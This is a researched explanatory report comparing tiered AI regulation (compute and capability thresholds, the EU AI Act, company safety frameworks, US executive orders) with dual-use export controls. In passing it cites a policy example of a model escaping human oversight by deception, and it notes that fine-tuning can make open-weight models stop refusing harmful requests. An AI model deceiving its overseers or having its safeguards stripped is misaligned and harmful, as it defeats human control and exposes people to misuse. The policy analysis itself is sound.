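# Tiered obligations for foundation models, compared with dual-use export controls

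## Foundation models, dual-use technology and how export controls work

Tiered obligations for foundation models are legal duties that increase as a large AI model, or the company developing it, crosses successive thresholds. Governments have been writing and proposing such duties since about 2023. Dual-use export controls, which are much older, let a government decide whether goods, software or technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses may go to a particular foreign buyer. Drafters in both fields have to pick a few items out of a large and mostly harmless class, and describe them in terms that a company can check against its own product. Export control officials have done this for decades with computers, encryption and chemical manufacturing equipment, so their rules are an obvious source of guidance for the newer law.

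### Foundation models and their weights

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Training begins with a network of random numbers. A program feeds the network text, images or computer code, has it predict a missing piece, compares the prediction with the real piece, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The missing piece is itself the right answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Engineers call this self-supervision. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Laws usually count them as "parameters", which means nearly the same thing. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

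A hypothetical model, referred to here as the worked model, has 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token (a fragment of text, often a short word). Training it on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which requires a data centre full of specialised chips. At two bytes per parameter, the trained model's weights fill roughly five terabytes, so they fit on a single hard drive and anyone with access can copy them.

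Fine-tuning changes how a trained model behaves by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, usually with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. The same technique can make a model comply with dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, which matters for any law that judges a model by its behavior at release.

Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the training data and code are not public. Users can then run and fine-tune the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them or recall the copies.

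### What "dual-use" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules for exporting dual-use items. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The statute behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also counts law-enforcement uses, as Cremean notes in *AI Export Controls* (2025). Dual-use items are typical of what the EAR cover, but the rules also apply to purely civilian goods and to some military goods that do not warrant control under the State Department's separate arms regulations.

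President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 carried the phrase over to AI. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" by several features together. The model had to have broad training data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

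- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- escaping human control or oversight by deception.

Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition, so a developer could not avoid the label by training its model to refuse.

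The order borrowed the term "dual-use" loosely from export controls. Under the EAR, an item can be dual-use simply because it has both civilian and military applications, whereas the order also required a model to reach a certain level of performance. The order's first two examples follow the export control pattern, in which an ordinary product becomes dangerous when a hostile buyer obtains it. In the third, the danger comes from the model itself, even without a hostile buyer. The order also required no licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that it instead put reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. The reports were to go to BIS, which also licenses exports. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but policy writing still uses the term.

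### Who writes the lists

Control lists mostly begin in international forums. The best known is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which about forty states agree common lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods and technologies. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and rules on its own exporters' licence applications. The Arrangement itself is not a treaty and issues no licences. In December 2005, the members agreed on a new formula for measuring computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into the EAR the following April. The 2021 decisions took longer to implement, and the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took effect in February 2023. China is not a member and keeps its own control list.

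The United States lists controlled dual-use items on the Commerce Control List. It has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each has the same five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Technology here means know-how, such as blueprints and process instructions.

The European Union's counterpart is Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation. It applies directly in every member state, and its Annex I merges the entries agreed in Wassenaar and the other forums into one common list. National authorities issue most of the licences. The American and European lists share a numbering system, so an exporter can often look up the same code in both, though the wording under it sometimes differs.

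### One entry taken apart

An entry's code is its Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Take 2B350, which covers equipment for making chemicals. The 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, last digits between 300 and 399 mark a control over chemical and biological weapons. The current text of the entry, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, runs to several pages of tanks, valves, pumps and pipes. For reaction vessels it comes down to this:

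| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Item description | Reaction vessels and reactors, with or without agitators |
| Technical parameters | Internal volume above 100 and below 20,000 litres, and every surface touching the chemicals made of one of eight materials, among them glass, titanium, tantalum and high-nickel alloys |
| Reasons for control | Chemical and biological weapons (CB); anti-terrorism (AT) |
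| Destinations | The countries marked in CB Column 2 and AT Column 1 of a separate Country Chart |
| Licence exceptions | Low-value shipments, up to $2,000, to a broad group of countries, minus those of chemical and biological weapons concern |

Nothing in the technical parameters measures danger. The volume band leaves out laboratory glassware at one end and the largest industrial vessels at the other. The materials matter because they resist corrosion, and many ingredients of chemical weapons eat through ordinary steel. A vessel of the same size in common stainless steel, with perhaps 8 to 10 per cent nickel, falls outside 2B350. It lands in entry 2B999, whose number belongs to a band for anti-terrorism, regional stability and United Nations sanctions. Officials chose volume and alloy as stand-ins that a manufacturer can read off a data sheet. (How they choose and revise such numbers is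 a subject of its own.)

The notes to the entry address errors that arise from using proxies. One exempts equipment specially designed for civil work such as food processing, but only if its design also makes it unsuitable for handling weapons ingredients. Under another, exporters ignore interchangeable gaskets, seals and screws when checking materials. Without that note, a single rubber ring would exempt a reactor from control, because not "all surfaces" would be of a listed material.

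Export controls define an item separately from the destinations that require a licence. Entry 2B350 comes from the Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) added critical components to the entry after an Australia Group meeting in October 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) later moved the entry from CB Column 3 to CB Column 2, which extended the chemical and biological licence requirement from certain countries of concern to many more destinations. The bureau could do this without changing the entry's technical criteria, such as those on litres or nickel. CB Column 1 is stricter still, and the bureau requires a licence to send items in it to any destination, including Australia, Canada and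 the United Kingdom.

### The exporter's questions, in order

An American firm that wants to sell a 500-litre glass-lined reactor abroad would follow the 29 steps in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, which amount to five questions.

US export rules generally cover goods leaving the country, unless another agency has exclusive charge of them. They can also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology. Technology and software that are already public are mostly exempt, except for some encryption software and files used to make firearms. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

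The firm classifies its own product against the control list. It may ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give, but if the firm wrongly decides that it doesn't need a licence, the requirement still applies. The reactor matches entry 2B350. If it had matched no entry, it would have fallen into a residual class called EAR99.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on its destination. The exporter finds the buyer's country on the Country Chart and checks that row under the columns listed in the item's control-list entry. An X in any of those cells means the sale needs a licence, unless an exception applies. The exporter skips the chart for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which have their own embargo-type rules.

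An export that needs no licence under the list and the chart may still need one because of who will use it or for what. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The first three depend on the list and the chart, but the other seven apply, unless the text provides otherwise, to everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items. They include bans on dealings with people who have lost their export privileges, sales for prohibited end uses, and support by Americans for weapons proliferation anywhere. A seller who knows that a customer will use an unlisted heater in a chemical weapons programme therefore needs a licence for the heater. Lawyers call these end-use and end-user controls, or catch-all controls, and the EU regulation has its own version in Article 4. They cover items the list misses, but they depend on what the seller knows or ought to suspect about the buyer.

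**Does an exception apply?** To export without a licence, the firm needs an exception for every licence requirement that applies. The $2,000 limit in 2B350 might cover a spare valve, but almost certainly not a reactor. Exceptions generally don't override the seven prohibitions that extend beyond the list. If no exception fits, the firm applies for a licence and waits for a decision.

### Licensing a transfer and regulating a developer

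Only one of those five questions is purely about the reactor. Most of the others concern the sale, so a manufacturer may be free to sell the same reactor to one buyer, need a licence to sell it to another, and be unable to sell it to a third. Building the reactor creates no obligations to BIS, and if a domestic customer misuses it, other laws apply.

Tiered AI laws assign duties to developers based on the models they build. Executive Order 14110 applied even to developers who only intended to build a model above its threshold, before there was anything to transfer. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, explain that the provider is generally the developer, wherever it has its headquarters, so long as it makes the model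 available in the EU. A company could avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, though Smith and colleagues doubt that large companies would do so for long. Once the Act applies, the developer's duty to test its model does not depend on who the customer is.

Export controls can specify a reactor's volume because it is known before the reactor leaves the factory. By contrast, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the most advanced models are expected to have capabilities that nobody can readily predict beforehand, or even identify straight after training. A licensing officer could learn little about these capabilities from a data sheet, so it makes sense to require the developer to find out what the model can do.

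Some measures fall between tiered obligations and export controls. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this to the treatment of sensors and lasers on the Wassenaar lists. Like export licensing, the review comes before a transfer, but it is voluntary and covers the model's cyber capabilities rather than its destination.

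The two approaches differ most clearly when a developer posts its model's weights online for anyone to download. If the maker of the worked model did this, an export lawyer would first ask whether publication had taken the weights outside the EAR, as it generally does for software. Under the AI Act, the model's training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities, and models in that class get no open-source exemption. The developer must still evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, even if most people who download it live outside Europe.

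## Thresholds based on training compute and model size

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute is a proxy for danger that the developer can calculate and an official can check. The volume range for chemical reactors in dual-use entry 2B350 is the same kind of proxy.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute suits lawmakers better than other measures. Because chips are expensive, developers plan large training runs carefully and know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the developer's data or code. The expense of large runs also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about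 $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though critics dispute how far this holds.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a practical reason for using training compute as the measure. It combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data into one figure, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

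### Estimating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

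The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. The worked model has a different design, called mixture-of-experts. Its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The others sit idle and cost no arithmetic. P therefore has to be the 50 billion active parameters:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

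Using all 2.5 trillion parameters instead would give 6 × 10^26, fifty times too much. The choice matters because the worked model falls on different sides of different lines:

| Line | Worked model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | Below, by a factor of about eight |
| Two trillion parameters | 2.5 trillion | Above |

A dense model with 50 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would use the same compute but fall far below the parameter threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this a weakness of parameter thresholds, because a developer can add experts or prune parameters without changing a model's capabilities much. Some drafters still include parameter counts, as Chinese legal scholars did in a 2024 draft law that also listed compute and scale of use.

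Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second running at half that speed. At that rate, the model in the worked example would need about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for four weeks.

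The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. For the model in the worked example, that margin runs from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. The developer must make the estimate before the main training run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the estimate to two significant digits.

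### What the total includes

The formula covers one training run, but developers usually do more work on a model before release. The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission reads this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning and any other training that changes the weights | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
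| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any earlier weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
| Low-precision arithmetic, at the same weight as any other | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training |

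Failed experiments don't count either, if all they contribute is what the staff learned from them.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They note that research linking compute to performance mostly measures pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent more compute. The largest increase they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. They also argue that developers fine-tune the same model many times, so recalculating the total each time would be inconvenient. These points were reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems after pre-training. A total that excludes it could miss a substantial part of the compute used.

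### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that it was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the main threshold would have missed them. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits these tools at all, because data quality matters more to their abilities and there is little research on scaling in biology.

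The order's main threshold was above the training compute of every model known at the time, while the EU set its threshold within the range used to train the most advanced models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's stated reason, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), was that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough. The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission will usually treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

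President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the US federal threshold of 10^26 operations, but other rules and laws use the same number. Earlier that month, BIS had used it in ECCN 4E091, an export control entry for model weights. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, uses 10^26 too.

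The EU's 10^25 threshold appears not to have changed. The Commission can revise it without new legislation, and in August 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would present a plan to do so to member states in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, but the summary in *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes delays to rules for high-risk systems and two new prohibitions, and reports that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. That would include the 10^25 presumption, which had applied since August 2025.

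The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one officially reported model and a few estimated ones. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 and couldn't rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Many more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. When the Commission issued its guidelines, The Stack cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201. All these counts involve guesswork, because many developers publish too little for anyone to calculate their compute directly.

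### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute lowers a model's "loss", its error in predicting data, and that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. They add that more capable models pose more risk, because people can misuse them for worse things and because more people come to rely on them. These relationships are all imprecise, so compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk. They conclude that regulators should use it only to pick out models for closer examination, and should generally use better evidence to decide what safeguards to require. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

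The conclusion also holds only if regulators have no better measure at that stage and a closer look imposes a small enough burden that occasional mistakes are tolerable.

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, challenged the link between compute and capability in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, which builds models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them, turned the essay into a policy paper. One of its examples is Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Llama-3 8B also used less training compute, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, or roughly a fifth as much. Better data and longer training of a small network made up the difference.

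Heim and Koessler can accept cases like this because they claim only a correlation. Epoch AI's 2025 data suggest how strong it is. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models for which it already knew the true figure, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP one, but not to sort models close to a threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

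Epoch's choice of models also made a strong correlation more likely. It used only models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family, which removed much of the effect of older, less efficient training methods. It didn't apply the technique to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do long calculations before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Developers have since built many more such models, so the correlation among current models could well be weaker.

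Cohere also questions the link between capability and risk, because risk depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards. Its paper contrasts compute with low birth weight, which doctors have good evidence to treat as a predictor of harm. Heim and Koessler agree that risk depends heavily on context, but reply that regulators often use rough numbers to decide what to examine more closely. A number doesn't need to predict harm precisely for that purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

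Capability tests would be a closer proxy for risk, but they take far more work, developers can rig them, and they come too late to affect how developers train the model. Compute is much better than the alternatives on timing because it can be estimated before training starts.

The remaining premise, that mistakes are tolerable, is more plausible for models wrongly included than for models wrongly left out. A developer above the EU threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The model in the worked example would have a decent case, since Grok-3 took nearly forty times as much compute, and the European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also can't cite its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing the risk,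 not as proof that there is none.

A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem. Treating compute as only a first step doesn't solve it, because the model is never selected for closer review. To catch such models, the EU can also designate a model using other criteria, including its number of users and its benchmark results. The American placeholder threshold used only compute for general-purpose models.

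### Gaining capability without crossing the line

Algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models with less compute each year. Heim and Koessler don't regard this as evasion, since it happens gradually across the industry. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep it at the same level of capability, but this would bring in more and smaller developers. They could also raise it to keep the number of regulated companies manageable, which would leave more capable models unregulated. A provision in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 was meant to avoid this problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced this test with the $100 million cost floor, which narrowed the bill.

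**Distillation** trains a "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it could cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. That figure rests partly on comparisons between students and much larger teachers, and these comparisons don't show that the students were equally good. Their more direct evidence is an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute.

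Even the smaller saving would cut the worked model's training compute from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, though it does count the compute used to generate private training text. If the teacher were the same size as the worked model, generating a trillion tokens would add only about 10^23 FLOP, because it needs just the forward pass. A company could therefore train a large teacher, keep it in-house and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold.

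**Reusing weights** is harder to hide under EU rules. A developer can enlarge a small trained network and continue training it, saving an estimated 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, it was unclear how the AI Act treated this. The July 2025 guidelines require the developer to count the compute used to produce any weights it starts from, but mostly not the compute used to train a model whose behaviour it copies by distillation.

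Fine-tuning and similar improvements can add far more capability than their share of compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^25. They recommend choosing a threshold based on how finished products perform, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin for techniques not yet invented. They also argue that large models benefit from these techniques, so the ranking of models changes less than their absolute abilities do. A stable ranking helps a law aimed at "the most advanced" models, as the EU's is, but is less helpful if the concern is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, since a model can acquire that while remaining well behind the leaders.

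Heavy computation during use, or inference, may be the most serious gap in thresholds based on training compute. A model can generate many answers and pick the best, or work through a problem at length. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training computation. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP might then match the model in the worked example on suitable tasks. Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 order counted inference. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to include it, but users decide how much computation to use after release, so a developer couldn't report a reliable total beforehand. Having to repeat the extra computation for every answer offers some protection, but it may not deter an attacker who needs only one good answer.

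### When a modified model has a new provider

If another company fine-tunes a model, regulators also have to decide who is responsible for the resulting model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than one-third as much compute as the original training. For the worked model, one-third is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 13 trillion tokens. That would cost nearly $3 million in chip time by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. A hospital fine-tuning the model on medical notes would use far less compute.

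A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took should use one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (the EU's term for the class above 10^25 FLOP) and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original developer's further training always counts as work on the same model.

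Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model normally has duties only for the modification. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the obligations for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Pistillo and Villalobos arrived at a lower figure, 15 per cent, for when fine-tuning should count towards a model's total compute under American rules. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. In the data they used, loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and a 2 per cent drop in loss is large enough to distinguish from random variation. Achieving that drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, which they rounded up to a 15 per cent increase. By the same formula, a one-third increase lowers loss by about 4 per cent.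 A company could therefore use 20 per cent more compute to make the model in the worked example measurably better without becoming its provider in the EU.

Both percentages measure added training, but some dangerous changes require little of it. Fine-tuning the example model to stop refusing harmful requests would fall far below the one-third threshold, so someone who did this and reposted the weights would not normally become a provider.

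## Thresholds based on tested capabilities

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do when tested, such as giving a novice serious help with a weapon, regardless of how much compute its training took. Evaluators usually run these tests with the model's safeguards switched off, since someone may later remove them.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, meaning the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 in 10,000, and the attack would kill 100,000 people. The added risk would be ten expected deaths a year. Safeguards that stopped nine attackers in ten would cut that to one without changing the model's capability. Lawmakers care about risk, but nobody has reliable estimates of how likely such attacks are, so developers mostly set their thresholds on capability.

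A benchmark score is only the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94 per cent. Despite these similar scores, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished on a harder UK government test, described below, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. A score becomes a threshold only when someone has argued that models above it can do a particular dangerous thing.

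### From a threat to a trigger score

Setting a capability threshold starts with describing a threat in enough detail to identify the attackers and what they lack. For example, a small group with undergraduate science degrees might want to spread a known disease. They can read published papers and buy ordinary equipment, but they probably lack the experience to see why a procedure failed, and a model could supply some of that. If money were their main obstacle, a better chatbot would make little difference, and there would be no point in testing whether it could help them.

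The next step is to describe the worrying ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, describes AI systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The most direct test of a capability is a controlled trial in which some volunteers work with the model and others with only the internet, all on harmless stand-in tasks. These trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use written troubleshooting questions instead and compare the model's answers with those of specialists. This is weaker evidence, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

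The trigger score should be lower than the score at which a model would be dangerous. For example, if specialists average 60 on a 100-question test, and evaluators think a model scoring that high would seriously help people trying to cause harm, they might set the trigger at 45. The gap allows for ability that their testing missed and for improvements before the next round of tests. A model scoring 48 would then get a closer examination or stronger safeguards, even though nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

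Choosing the size of the margin is mostly guesswork. Anthropic's early policy used a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support that precision. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The new approach reflects the uncertainty better, but outsiders have less to check.

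Finally, the rules must specify what developers have to do when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and a model at that level also needs safeguards during development.

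### The developers' own thresholds

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The current version of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

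| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons | High: meaningful help to novices in making known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carrying out the whole process without people | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
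| Cyber | None | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: like giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster AI progress than in the past, or full automation of any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost |

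The companies agree most closely on biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind's wording mixes capability with risk because it refers to "expected harm", which depends on how many attackers there are and what they would do, and no test of the model alone can measure that.

The frameworks also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model only with the one before and report a small improvement every time, while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

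Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which is the largest gap in the table. The company can still restrict a model for its hacking ability, but the policy sets no level at which it must. A law that held each developer only to its own framework would treat two models with the same hacking ability differently.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, while OpenAI's test of speed requires a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 81 rather than 18 because the gains multiply. Anthropic also requires the doubling to be plausibly due to automated research. In July it added that AI tools that only offset a slowdown elsewhere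 would not count, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing a threshold also has less certain consequences at Anthropic than it once did. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. It promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a model that passes its AI research threshold.

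### Executive Order 14409

The US government set its own capability threshold in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, it contains no compute figure and relies on a secret test and voluntary cooperation.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber agency.

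A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two can jointly choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The purpose is to give defenders a head start. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

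The designation itself creates no duty to delay a release or fix anything. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would still be within the framework. The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as a basis for licensing, but they keep the licensing powers they hold under other laws, such as the Export Control Reform Act, and the order does not bind Congress.

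*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the benchmark, because it is secret. Companies also can't comment on the criteria, though they usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers' own governments may object to their giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

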